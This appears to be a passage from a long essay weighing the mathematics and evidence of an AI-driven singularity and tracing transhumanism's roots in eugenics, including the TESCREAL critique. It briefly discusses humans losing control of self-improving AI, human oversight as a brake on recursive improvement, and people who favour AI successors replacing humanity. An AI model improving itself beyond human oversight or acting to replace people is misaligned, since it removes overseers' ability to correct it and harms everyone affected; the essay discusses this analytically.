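Exponential growth never reaches a point where the quantity becomes infinite. Something that doubles every year will be about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. Double exponential growth is much faster but also stays finite. Kurzweil admits this. His singularity is the nearly vertical part of the curve, which looks like a break only to people with today's limited minds. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose objection Eden considers powerful, accepts acceleration and the emergence of superintelligence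 but sees no reason to expect a break. He argues that superintelligence would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier leaps in complexity.

To reach infinity in a finite time, a quantity has to grow more than in proportion to its size. Let x be the capability of AI. If its growth is proportional to x, then

dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt)

which is ordinary exponential growth from a starting value of x₀. If its growth is proportional to the square of x, then

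dx/dt = kx², so x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

and x becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kx₀), because the bottom of the fraction is then zero. Any power of x greater than one eventually has the same result.

It is easier to see why by looking at doubling times. With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. With growth proportional to x², each doubling takes half as long as the last. Suppose AI researchers need 24 months to double the capability of their systems. The improved systems work twice as fast on the next doubling, which takes 12 months, and the one after that takes 6. The total time is

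24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 48 months

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. (Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction adds up improvements, so there a finite total means that progress dies out. Here the sum is of months, and a finite total means that progress becomes infinite.)

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, however clever the machines become.

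| Doubling | Months needed, no minimum | Total months | Months needed, six-month minimum | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 6 | 48 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 6 | 54 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 6 | 60 |
| All later doublings | Ever closer to 0 | Never more than 48 | 6 each | Grows without limit |

The two columns are identical for the first three and a half years. After that, capability in this one doubles every six months, which is plain exponential growth and produces no singularity. At month 48, when the other column has reached infinity, AI is 16 times as capable as at the start.

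This will not reassure everyone, because capability that doubles every six months still grows more than a millionfold in ten years, and people could easily lose control of machines long before anything became infinite. But the speed of growth now depends on the minimum doubling time. If that minimum were two years instead of six months, there would be no acceleration, since each doubling would take 24 months, like the first.

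It is also not enough for the steps to get shorter. Doublings that take 24, 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months, where each figure is 24 divided by the number of the step, shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity. This is the pattern of double exponential growth. Adams's phases do not produce a singularity either. His law takes repeated square roots, so a phase of 300 years is followed by phases of about 17, 4, 2 and 1.4 years, which approach one year but never get shorter than that. He found an end to history only because he stopped after the four-year phase.

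### What could set a minimum

Some delays are technical. Developers need time to train a new model, manufacture chips, and build data centres and the power stations to run them. Smarter machines might shorten these delays by finding better methods, but concrete would still need time to set, and physical experiments would still take as long as the reactions involved.

Other delays are social. A company might test each system before using it to build the next one, or a government might require it to. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses such a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. AI companies would adopt "common limits" on their models and promise not to cross each one until they met an agreed standard for understanding and monitoring how AI behaves. They could base the limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts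 text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work with other companies on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not cover the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a company could make a model more useful for research without getting closer to the limit.

Delays of this kind will shrink along with everything else if AI also speeds up research on understanding and monitoring AI, because companies will then meet each standard sooner than the last. A delay removes the singularity from the calculation only if machines cannot shorten it, as with a waiting period written into law or the time people need to read the test results and decide. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. As long as people do this overseeing,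 their working speed limits how fast it can go.

Vinge would answer that somebody will skip the wait and win. Unlike a technical minimum, which holds for everybody, a social minimum therefore holds only if all the leading developers keep to it. Here the critics' complaint about neglected human influence is strongest against the mathematical argument, because the sum comes to 48 months only if the machines' designers, owners and regulators never add a delay of their own.

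### Limits and falling returns

Another objection is that the whole curve will flatten. The usual equation for an S-curve is

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

where L is the upper limit. When x is 1 per cent of the limit, the quantity grows at 99 per cent of the exponential rate, and when x is halfway there, it grows at half that rate. In the early stages, therefore, an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential one.

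Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose own research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks Kurzweil made this mistake. He argues that everything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, and that human progress is around the middle of one very large S-curve. According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long progress will take to level off. In 2001 Kurzweil also answered critics who compared technology to the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they ran out of food and space. He thought technology would not run out of resources in the same way, because each generation of tools helps to make the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new ideas. He expected the limits of matter and energy to constrain technology only after this century.

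Kurzweil's reply to Modis is a large concession, because the shape of the curve can no longer prove that a singularity is coming. Whether one comes depends on the height at which the curve flattens. There will be no singularity if progress levels off just below human intelligence, but if it levels off when machines are a million times cleverer than people, singularitarians will be right about almost everything that worries or excites them, even though Modis will be right about the mathematics.

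Nobody can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off, as Modis's own record illustrates. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini point out that the figure for the United States has since reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. Modis had called his forecast a rough notion rather than a scientific prediction, but the gap suggests that "natural" limits can move when people find new uses for a technology.

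The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that researchers were achieving less and less for the same effort in fields as different as computer chips, farming and cancer. Fisher and Severini report that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and present this as a serious problem for anyone who expects progress to accelerate.

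If that is right, countries and companies have to double their research effort every 13 years, or raise it by about 5.5 per cent a year, to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Kurzweil's smooth curves can therefore hide rising research spending, and the growth they show stays smooth only while people agree to fund it.

But falling research productivity does not by itself rule out a singularity. In the example of doublings that take 24, 12 and 6 months, every doubling requires the same amount of research, and the machines do it twice as fast each time. Suppose instead that each doubling requires one and a half times as much research as the last. The doublings then take 24, 18 and 13.5 months, and the total for the whole series is 96 months rather than 48, which is still finite. If each doubling requires exactly twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes 24 months and growth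 is exponential. If it requires more than twice as much, the doublings take longer and longer. In this model, a singularity therefore occurs only if AI's research speed grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires.

Bloom and colleagues measured research by people, who take decades to raise and educate. A company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computers to run it, so research effort might grow much faster than 5.5 per cent a year. But Fisher and Severini also discuss work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues on bottlenecks, where slow innovation in one industry holds back every industry that depends on it. They describe the future as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster, and remains roughly steady if the two keep pace.

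### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Good had no working examples, but AI companies can now measure how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

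This unevenness matters because the slowest part of a project limits the whole. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would finish at most twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90 per cent of the work. A company can therefore automate much of its research before it sees anything like an explosion, and progress may then speed up sharply as AI takes over the last few human tasks.

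Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI and had unusual access to the company. METR presents it cautiously in its own account, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

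A company that doubles its speed in a year has gone from taking 24 months per step to taking 12. A single doubling is compatible with the next step taking 6 months, as in a singularity, or 12 months again.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in about April 2024. At roughly that time, companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on models that reason before they answer. This fits Kurzweil's view that progress speeds up when a new method takes over. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, exponential improvement in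 AI scores may partly reflect how the test measures capability.

Kaplan's article says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders tend to assume. This helps Good's argument, because an AI system can improve an algorithm by thinking and running experiments, but it can't build a chip factory that way. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips or electricity could still slow the feedback loop.

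Companies could settle some of these questions by publishing more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company regularly report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A series of these figures would show whether each step was taking less time than the last and whether human oversight was slowing the process.

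Vinge thought competition made a deliberate slowdown impossible, but leading AI researchers are now asking for one. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at the same time Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

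## How the aim of improving the species passed from eugenics to transhumanism

Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the argument for an intelligence explosion, and heredity plays almost no part in it. But many singularitarians also want human beings to have better minds and bodies, an aim that biologists, some of them eugenicists, were promoting long before electronic computers existed. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru conclude that singularitarianism and six related ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, have eugenic roots.

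A movement may have its roots in the people, texts or aims of an earlier one. Some of its members may have belonged to the earlier movement, which membership lists can show, or they may have borrowed from its texts, which citations can show. Two movements may also share an aim without any contact between them, so shared aims are the easiest link to find but reveal the least about where a movement came from.

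### Galton's definition and the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In a 1904 lecture he defined it as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" and of those that develop these qualities to the full. He wanted gifted families to have more children, and thought people could improve the species more quickly and kindly than natural selection does. He hoped the nation would take up eugenics like a new religion.

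Galton's definition states an aim but no method. His followers distinguished positive eugenics, which encourages some people to have children, from negative eugenics, which discourages or prevents others. Governments mostly chose the negative kind. In the early twentieth century, left-leaning progressives as well as right-wing racists worried that medicine and welfare allowed too many "unfit" people to survive and have children.

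Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, reports that the United States forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963. The main victims were mentally disabled, but officials also targeted deaf, blind and epileptic people, orphans and the homeless. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927. Canada, Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland also had state sterilisation programmes, and in Germany the Nazis progressed from compulsory sterilisation to mass murder. Britain never passed a sterilisation law, although its Eugenics Society campaigned in the 1930s for a law allowing voluntary sterilisation.

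### Haldane's artificial wombs and Bernal's cylinders

The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane gave *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* as a talk in Cambridge in 1923, and the short book based on it became a bestseller. He expected genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer. He also predicted ectogenesis, the growth of babies in artificial wombs.

Haldane described this future through an imaginary essay, written 150 years later by a rather stupid undergraduate. In it, fewer than a third of English children are carried by a mother. Only a small number of exceptional men and women become the ancestors of the next generation, and each generation produces more first-class music and fewer thieves. The undergraduate believes that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed, because the "less desirable" members of the population were having the most children.

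Eugenicists commonly feared this, and their usual remedy was to choose who would become parents. But Haldane mocked the idea of a eugenics official who would assign people their partners. Ectogenesis made the official unnecessary, since people could love whomever they liked while laboratories produced the children from other parents. Haldane did not dwell on who would choose those parents. He expected people to be disgusted, and wrote that "every biological invention is a perversion" to those who first see it.

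Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* explains that the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) in response to Haldane's speculations. Bernal thought eugenics might eventually produce beautiful, healthy and long-lived people, but that they would still be the same species. He thought altering heredity directly, which he called Haldane's favourite method, could go further, but would be slow and limited by flesh and blood.

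Bernal therefore proposed to rebuild the individual. A person would start life in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, which Bernal compared to the larval stage of an insect. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder and connect it to mechanical limbs and new sense organs. Brains could also be wired together into a compound mind that would outlive any of its members. He worried that humanity would divide in two, with the mechanised half leaving for space and the rest living on Earth in a kind of human zoo, managed so well that they would be unaware of their keepers.

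The link between these two books is well documented, because Bernal named Haldane and borrowed his factories. But Bernal's cylinder has nothing to do with inborn qualities, so it falls outside Galton's definition of eugenics. Bernal kept the eugenicists' wish for superior human beings but gave up on breeding as the means, which puts him closer than Haldane to the later singularitarians.

### Julian Huxley in the Eugenics Society

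The biologist Julian Huxley helped found modern evolutionary theory and became the first director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations' agency for education, science and culture. He was also vice-president of the British Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and its president from 1959 to 1962.

Julian Huxley rejected Nazi race science. In *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon argued that "Aryan" was a term for languages and had no meaning in biology, that every European nation was a mixture, and that scientists should speak of "ethnic groups" rather than races. A year later he told the Eugenics Society that nobody could compare the genetic quality of social classes until the classes lived in similar conditions. In 1939 he and J. B. S. Haldane signed a statement by geneticists that condemned racial prejudice and called for economic equality. It also called for people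 to guide human heredity deliberately, though by voluntary means.

Huxley therefore objected to racism and bad evidence, but not to eugenics. In 1946, as UNESCO's first head, he wrote that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years. He wanted the agency to inform the public about the subject so that "much that now is unthinkable may at least become thinkable".

### What Huxley meant by transhumanism

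Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces Huxley's transhumanism to February 1951, when Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future. He presented it in a public lecture that year. Writers usually date his transhumanism to a 1957 essay. The Canadian philosopher W. D. Lighthall had already used the word in 1940.

Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" begins by saying that, after a thousand million years of evolution, the universe is becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings. Humans now direct the future of evolution on Earth, he writes, as if they had been appointed to run a business without being asked. He believes their duty is to explore what human nature could become and to create conditions in which it can develop. Most lives so far have been short and miserable, he argues, and even the luckiest people live far below their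 capacity. "The human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself," he writes, and he thinks it can do so as a whole rather than through an occasional saint or genius.

Huxley says very little about how to improve the species. The anthropologist Abou Farman, in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, points out that the essay mentions neither space travel nor reproductive technology, though Huxley and his fellow scientists loved to speculate about both. It discusses the inner life and "techniques of spiritual development" instead. It doesn't propose a breeding programme either. It comes closest in a passage on overpopulation, where Huxley says the world should aim for "quality of people, not mere quantity" and needs a concerted policy to limit population growth.

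Two years after the essay appeared, Huxley became president of the Eugenics Society, and in the 1960s he proposed that couples use sperm from carefully chosen donors, a practice he called "pre-adoption". He probably saw transhumanism and eugenics as parts of one project, in which humanity takes charge of its evolution, though a reader who knew only the essay could reasonably take it for a hopeful sermon.

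Historians disagree about how harshly to judge Huxley's eugenics. Dunér finds that Huxley's later version was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion. As early as 1926, Huxley had called it a travesty to associate eugenics with "eugenic policemen". The historian Paul Weindling suggests that Huxley kept eugenics respectable after the war by linking it to human rights. Dunér considers this judgment too severe but revealing, because later enthusiasts could adopt a vision that looked liberal and concerned with individuals.

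Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. He held office in the eugenics movement and wrote transhumanism's best-known early text, and in both roles he wanted to improve human beings. How closely later transhumanists are connected to eugenics depends on how much they drew on his ideas.

### How the word reached the Extropians

Huxley died in 1975, thirteen years before More launched *Extropy*, so he could not have belonged to both circles. His word "transhumanism" reached the later circle by several routes, and some of the people who passed it on did not know where it came from.

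In 1965 the American writer D. S. Halacy borrowed Julian Huxley's "transhuman" in a book on cyborgs, which combine human bodies with machines. Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who founded cryonics, used "transhuman" and "transhumanity" in *Man into Superman* (1972). He wrote several pages about Aldous Huxley but did not cite Julian, and later said he couldn't remember where he had first met the word. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who changed his name to FM-2030, began using "transhuman" in the late 1960s and gave it another meaning, a person in transition to a posthuman future.

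The aim of improving the species also reached transhumanism through the psychologist Timothy Leary, an advocate of psychedelic drugs. In 1965 he co-edited a collection that reprinted an essay by Julian Huxley on drugs as a possible way to enhance humans. Leary later befriended Natasha Vita-More, a leading Extropian, and Max More put Leary's *Info-Psychology* on a list of books that expressed Extropian ideas.

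These routes are good evidence that Huxley's vocabulary, and some of his thinking about evolution, circulated among the people who influenced the Extropians. But the evidence that the Extropians inherited his eugenics is weak, since people could have borrowed all of this without reading what he wrote for the Eugenics Society. Dunér, whose book argues for continuity, concedes that the broader trends would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never used the word "transhumanism".

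Transhumanists eventually acknowledged Huxley. The *Transhumanist FAQ* credits More with first publishing transhumanism as a philosophy in 1990, and distinguishes his version from Huxley's because Huxley wanted "man remaining man". More wanted to go beyond the human, and in a later version of his principles, reprinted by The Rational Argumentator as *Principles of Extropy*, he described present-day humans as a "transitional stage between our animal heritage and our posthuman future". But the contrast is less sharp than the FAQ makes it, because Huxley's essay ends by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct human ancestor.

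### Bostrom's insider history

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his history of transhumanism is the one the movement's members are most likely to know. He begins with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who searched for a herb of immortality, and continues through the Renaissance, Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment. He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether medicine could lengthen life without a fixed limit, and Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and wake up a century later. He considers transhumanism at least as close to the nineteenth-century liberal John Stuart Mill as to his contemporary Friedrich Nietzsche, whose "overman" involved personal growth rather than technology.

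Bostrom describes the sterilisations and the Nazi murders, and admits that progressives as well as racists supported eugenics. But he treats eugenics as an episode adjacent to transhumanism, from which transhumanists learned a lesson. When he introduces Huxley shortly afterwards, he mentions UNESCO and the World Wildlife Fund but not the Eugenics Society, so a reader would not learn that the person who popularised the movement's name had been a leading eugenicist. The 2005 web version also dates Huxley's passage to a book of 1927, thirty years too early, which the later reprint corrects to 1957.

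His account of how eugenics ended is also too simple. In his account, the Holocaust discredited the eugenics movement "in all its forms", though some milder programmes continued for years, and optimistic futurists turned to space travel, medicine and computers. But Dunér shows that eminent scientists, including Huxley, Haldane and the geneticist Hermann Muller, kept arguing for eugenics into the 1960s. According to the historian Diane Paul, most pioneers of human genetics were active eugenicists. In the late 1960s the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer openly called genetic engineering a "new eugenics".

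Bostrom prefers to trace transhumanism back as far as Gilgamesh, but Gilgamesh and many transhumanists share only the aim of living forever. If a shared aim is enough to make him a forerunner, then Galton is one too, because he shared the transhumanist aim of improving human minds and lived much closer in time.

### What the Extropians kept and what they rejected

The Extropians wanted better minds and bodies at least as much as Haldane and Huxley had. More's 1992 principles, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, call for greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to natural and biological limits on personal development. Genetics was one tool among many, and Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* lists genetic engineering alongside AI, nanotechnology and devices that connect brains to computers.

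They rejected any role for the state in deciding who should improve and how. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes More's prediction that "individuals, couples or groups will decide on the genetic constitution of their children". He had no doubt parents would eliminate "deficiencies" and try to give their children good mental health, strong bodies and stable emotions. He added, "There should be no authoritarian government control over such choices."

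Galton would have recognised More's goal and talk of deficiencies, but More left the decision to future parents, whereas under the American sterilisation laws officials decided who was unfit to have children. The parents' choice is still not purely personal, because they are transforming somebody else, unlike an adult who takes a drug to improve her own memory. The Extropian ideal of self-transformation does not define how far parents may go.

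The Extropians knew that other transhumanists might want the state involved. In a 1999 mailing-list message, More quoted the Extropians' FAQ, which describes hypothetical "technocratic transhumanists" who would set up an elite to decide which genetic modifications people may or must have. The FAQ gives this as an example of a view incompatible with Extropian thinking. By the Extropians' own account, then, compulsory eugenics is compatible with transhumanism in general, though not with their libertarian politics.

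More did not think he had solved every difficulty. *Extropy* advertised a recording of a talk in which he asked how humankind could change its nature "without the oppression of central control and social engineering". He later moved away from libertarianism and replaced his principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control.

Medicine had already moved in the same direction, independently of the Extropians. The geneticist Sheldon Reed coined "genetic counselling" in 1947, and during the 1950s it became the norm for counsellors to serve the patient rather than the population. Doctors then learned to diagnose genetic disorders during pregnancy, and many parents were already making the kind of choices More later wrote about. In the United States, doctors had made only about 5,000 of these diagnoses before 1976, but soon they were making at least 20,000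 a year, according to figures that Dunér takes from the historian Daniel Kevles.

Some of the old arguments survived the change in who decides. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer proposed that parents who used a selected sperm donor would feel a deeper bond with the child, because it would embody their ideals. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. There is no sign that he took the idea from Brewer. Anyone trying to persuade parents rather than compel them has to explain what they would gain, and a more lovable child is an obvious benefit.

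### Where the singularitarians joined

Vinge's 1993 essay connects the singularity with the biologists' older aim, since one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was to improve the human brain biologically. But the other three depended largely on better computer hardware, which interested him much more. One of these was to link people and computers, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had suggested something similar at a 1963 symposium on the future of man. Price thought machines could let people "plug in to each other intellectually", forming a collective super-genius that would speed up invention. Huxley, who was at the symposium, told him he was greatly interested.

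The link between singularitarians and Extropians is much firmer. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the Extropians' mailing list, and the first singularitarians branched off from that circle. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's "intellectual heritage" came from transhumanism and Extropianism, and he praised both for their individualism and dislike of authority. He also inherited their aim of improving the species. He imagined "intelligence-enhanced humans" making an impact as the singularity began, and listed AI, "neurohacking" and connections between brains and computers as ways to exceed human intelligence.

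He traced the movement further back to the transhumanists' free-market anarchism, which he thought had grown out of libertarian science fiction, and that in turn out of science and engineering. He did not mention Galton or Huxley. This is only one participant's account of his own intellectual origins, and people are seldom reliable about predecessors they would prefer not to have. But his account fits the other evidence, since Huxley died before Yudkowsky was born and the connection between them is mostly borrowed vocabulary.

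At seventeen, in a passage quoted by Philosophy for Life, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tried to make people cleverer would have to show that the work had nothing to do with the Nazi idea of a "master race". His later rule that singularitarians must share humanity's fate was similarly meant to distance the aim of improving people from that idea.

Yudkowsky also had a practical reason not to try to improve heredity. Even a very successful breeding programme needs about twenty years for each generation, and in 2000 he hoped for a singularity within five years. Bernal had also complained in 1929 that heredity was too slow, and had turned from germ cells to machinery. Yudkowsky went further and proposed to build the superior mind from scratch, with no human brain inside it.

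Similar ideas can also arise independently. In 1917 Huxley drew a graph of evolution with a critical point at which progress suddenly speeds up, because mental abilities have begun to matter more for survival than bodily ones. The graph looks much like a singularitarian's chart. Dunér reproduces it from Huxley's papers in a university archive in Texas, and Vinge and Yudkowsky are unlikely to have seen it there.

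## Whether enhancing humans or replacing them with machines is eugenics

Gebru and Torres published their argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that humans or their successors will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a public conversation with Gebru, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the TESCREAL bundle and singularitarianism a version of it that stresses the intelligence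 explosion.

The argument has four premises:

1. The seven ideologies descend from early twentieth-century eugenics, mainly through transhumanism.
2. Their followers still rank people by intelligence, as the eugenicists did.
3. They aim to create a superior successor to present-day human beings.
4. These ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that race harms people now.

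Gebru and Torres conclude that the values behind much of the work on AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition (*The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR). They want researchers to build systems with defined uses instead of AGI.

### What a shared ancestry proves

According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton until the 1970s, tried to change who had children, which would improve a population only over many generations. Second-wave eugenicists hoped to use genetic engineering and other new technologies to improve people within a single generation. On this account, first-wave eugenicists invented transhumanism, and second-wave eugenicists supplied better tools for pursuing it.

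Transhumanism does descend from eugenics through Huxley, who belonged to both movements, but the Extropians and singularitarians inherited more of his vocabulary than of his eugenics. The connection is even harder to find in effective altruism. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* traces that movement to the philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and denies that any of them is a eugenicist. Torres would disagree about Singer, and in the Truthdig conversation cites a book from the 1980s in which, on Torres's reading, Singer endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Whether these movements descend from eugenics therefore depends partly on how widely one defines it.

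The same post objects more generally that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. If descent from eugenicists were enough to make something eugenicist, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist. According to the post, the political philosopher John Rawls also supported eugenics, and few people would reject his theory of justice for that reason.

This reply works well on questions of fact, since what Huxley did at the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether machines will be able to redesign themselves. But Gebru and Torres are also arguing about values, and a critic of values can use a movement's history to decide what to examine. Someone who learns that eugenicists designed an intelligence test has a reason to check what the test measures and who does badly on it, but still has to do the checking. A movement's origins alone therefore prove little,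 and the argument depends on whether the old attitudes persist.

### Ranking people by intelligence

Gebru and Torres quote discriminatory statements by leading figures in the bundle and point to support within it for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ they regard as scientific racism. Torres, who belonged to the longtermist movement for years, told Truthdig's audience that such attitudes "pop up everywhere" once one starts looking. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, also finds that the bundle relies on the first eugenicists' ideas about IQ.

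These quotations are weaker evidence about the argument for a singularity than about the people quoted and their associates, because the argument uses "intelligence" in a different sense. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It does not depend on IQ measuring people accurately, let alone measuring their worth. One can believe in an intelligence explosion without taking the eugenicists' worst step, which was to go from measuring ability to deciding who was worthy of having children.

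Singularitarians can also point out that Yudkowsky, in the *Principles*, wanted everyone to share in the singularity, whereas Galton favoured gifted families. *Whose Safety?* questions such promises of inclusion. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the "humanity" of these utopias has never included Black and marginalised people.

One way to test this is to look at whom AI development harms now. Gebru described Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said that five months of the job left him in such a state that he lost his family. An AI company can therefore promise to benefit everyone while its work harms poorer people, but this does not show that eugenic beliefs are the reason. Clothing manufacturers have also treated distant workers badly, without any theory of intelligence.

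### The superior successor and "digital eugenics"

Torres explains the third premise as a step transhumanists took beyond the older eugenicists. If breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, why not go on to create a superior species? *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) illustrates this ambition with an interview in which Peter Thiel was asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time, said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres writes that twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain groups to dominate within the human species, whereas Thiel apparently wants a new species.

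But Thiel also said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the view of people who would give up biology altogether.

Some hope to upload their minds to computers. Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain preserved for this purpose. Torres doubts that anyone could survive the procedure, because a computer can copy a program and so there could be two uploads of the same person. If one were then deleted, that person would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense. Torres concludes that an upload would be somebody else, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci's description of uploading as an expensive form of suicide. The philosopher Derek Parfit, however, argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, and that this could matter just as much even if the survivor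 were not strictly the same person.

Others would let separate AI systems take over. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out human beings, and some who consider it unethical to have a "bio baby". In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor".

Whether enhancing humans or replacing them with machines is eugenics depends on whether the word refers to an aim or a practice. Eugenicists interfered with who was born, which most of the practices in this debate don't do.

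| Practice | Who decides | What happens to inherited traits |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sterilisation | Officials | They try to change the population's traits |
| Embryo selection | Parents, using tests that companies sell | Parents choose which child is born |
| Drugs or implants for adults | The adult | Nothing |
| Mind uploading | The person uploading | Nothing, since a program has no genes |
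| AI successors | Developers, for everyone | Nothing, unless human reproduction ends |

Only the people who tell others not to have babies are trying to influence reproduction directly. Torres's term fits the rest only if wanting to replace inferior beings with superior ones is enough to make someone a eugenicist.

The eugenics label may even make AI successors sound less alarming than they are, because Galton expected humanity to continue. The obvious objection to replacing eight billion people is that they would die and have not consented, and this objection doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Many singularitarians make it themselves, and Yudkowsky's campaign to stop AI development is based on it, whatever Torres suspects about his longer-term aims.

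### Whether these ideas drive AI research

In the reference article *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that the race between DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals grew out of the movement. There is good evidence for this, at least for the companies' founding. Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, was debating friendly AI with Yudkowsky in 2008. Ben Goertzel, a leading modern cosmist, co-edited an early book on AGI in 2007. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) recounts a recent New York Times profile that describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

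Gebru and Torres trace several harms to the goal of building a system that can do anything. Engineers normally test a product against a description of what it should do, such as the maximum load of a bridge or the conditions a medical scanner must detect. A system meant to do anything has no such description, so no set of tests can establish what people may safely use it for. Such systems also need enormous amounts of data and energy. A company that warns of future extinction can also present itself as a safety organisation while escaping blame for what its products do today.

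Most of these criticisms don't depend on the history of eugenics. Someone who had never heard of Galton could agree that a general-purpose system is hard to test. The history adds an explanation of why companies chose to pursue such a system, and critics of TESCREAL have attacked that explanation.

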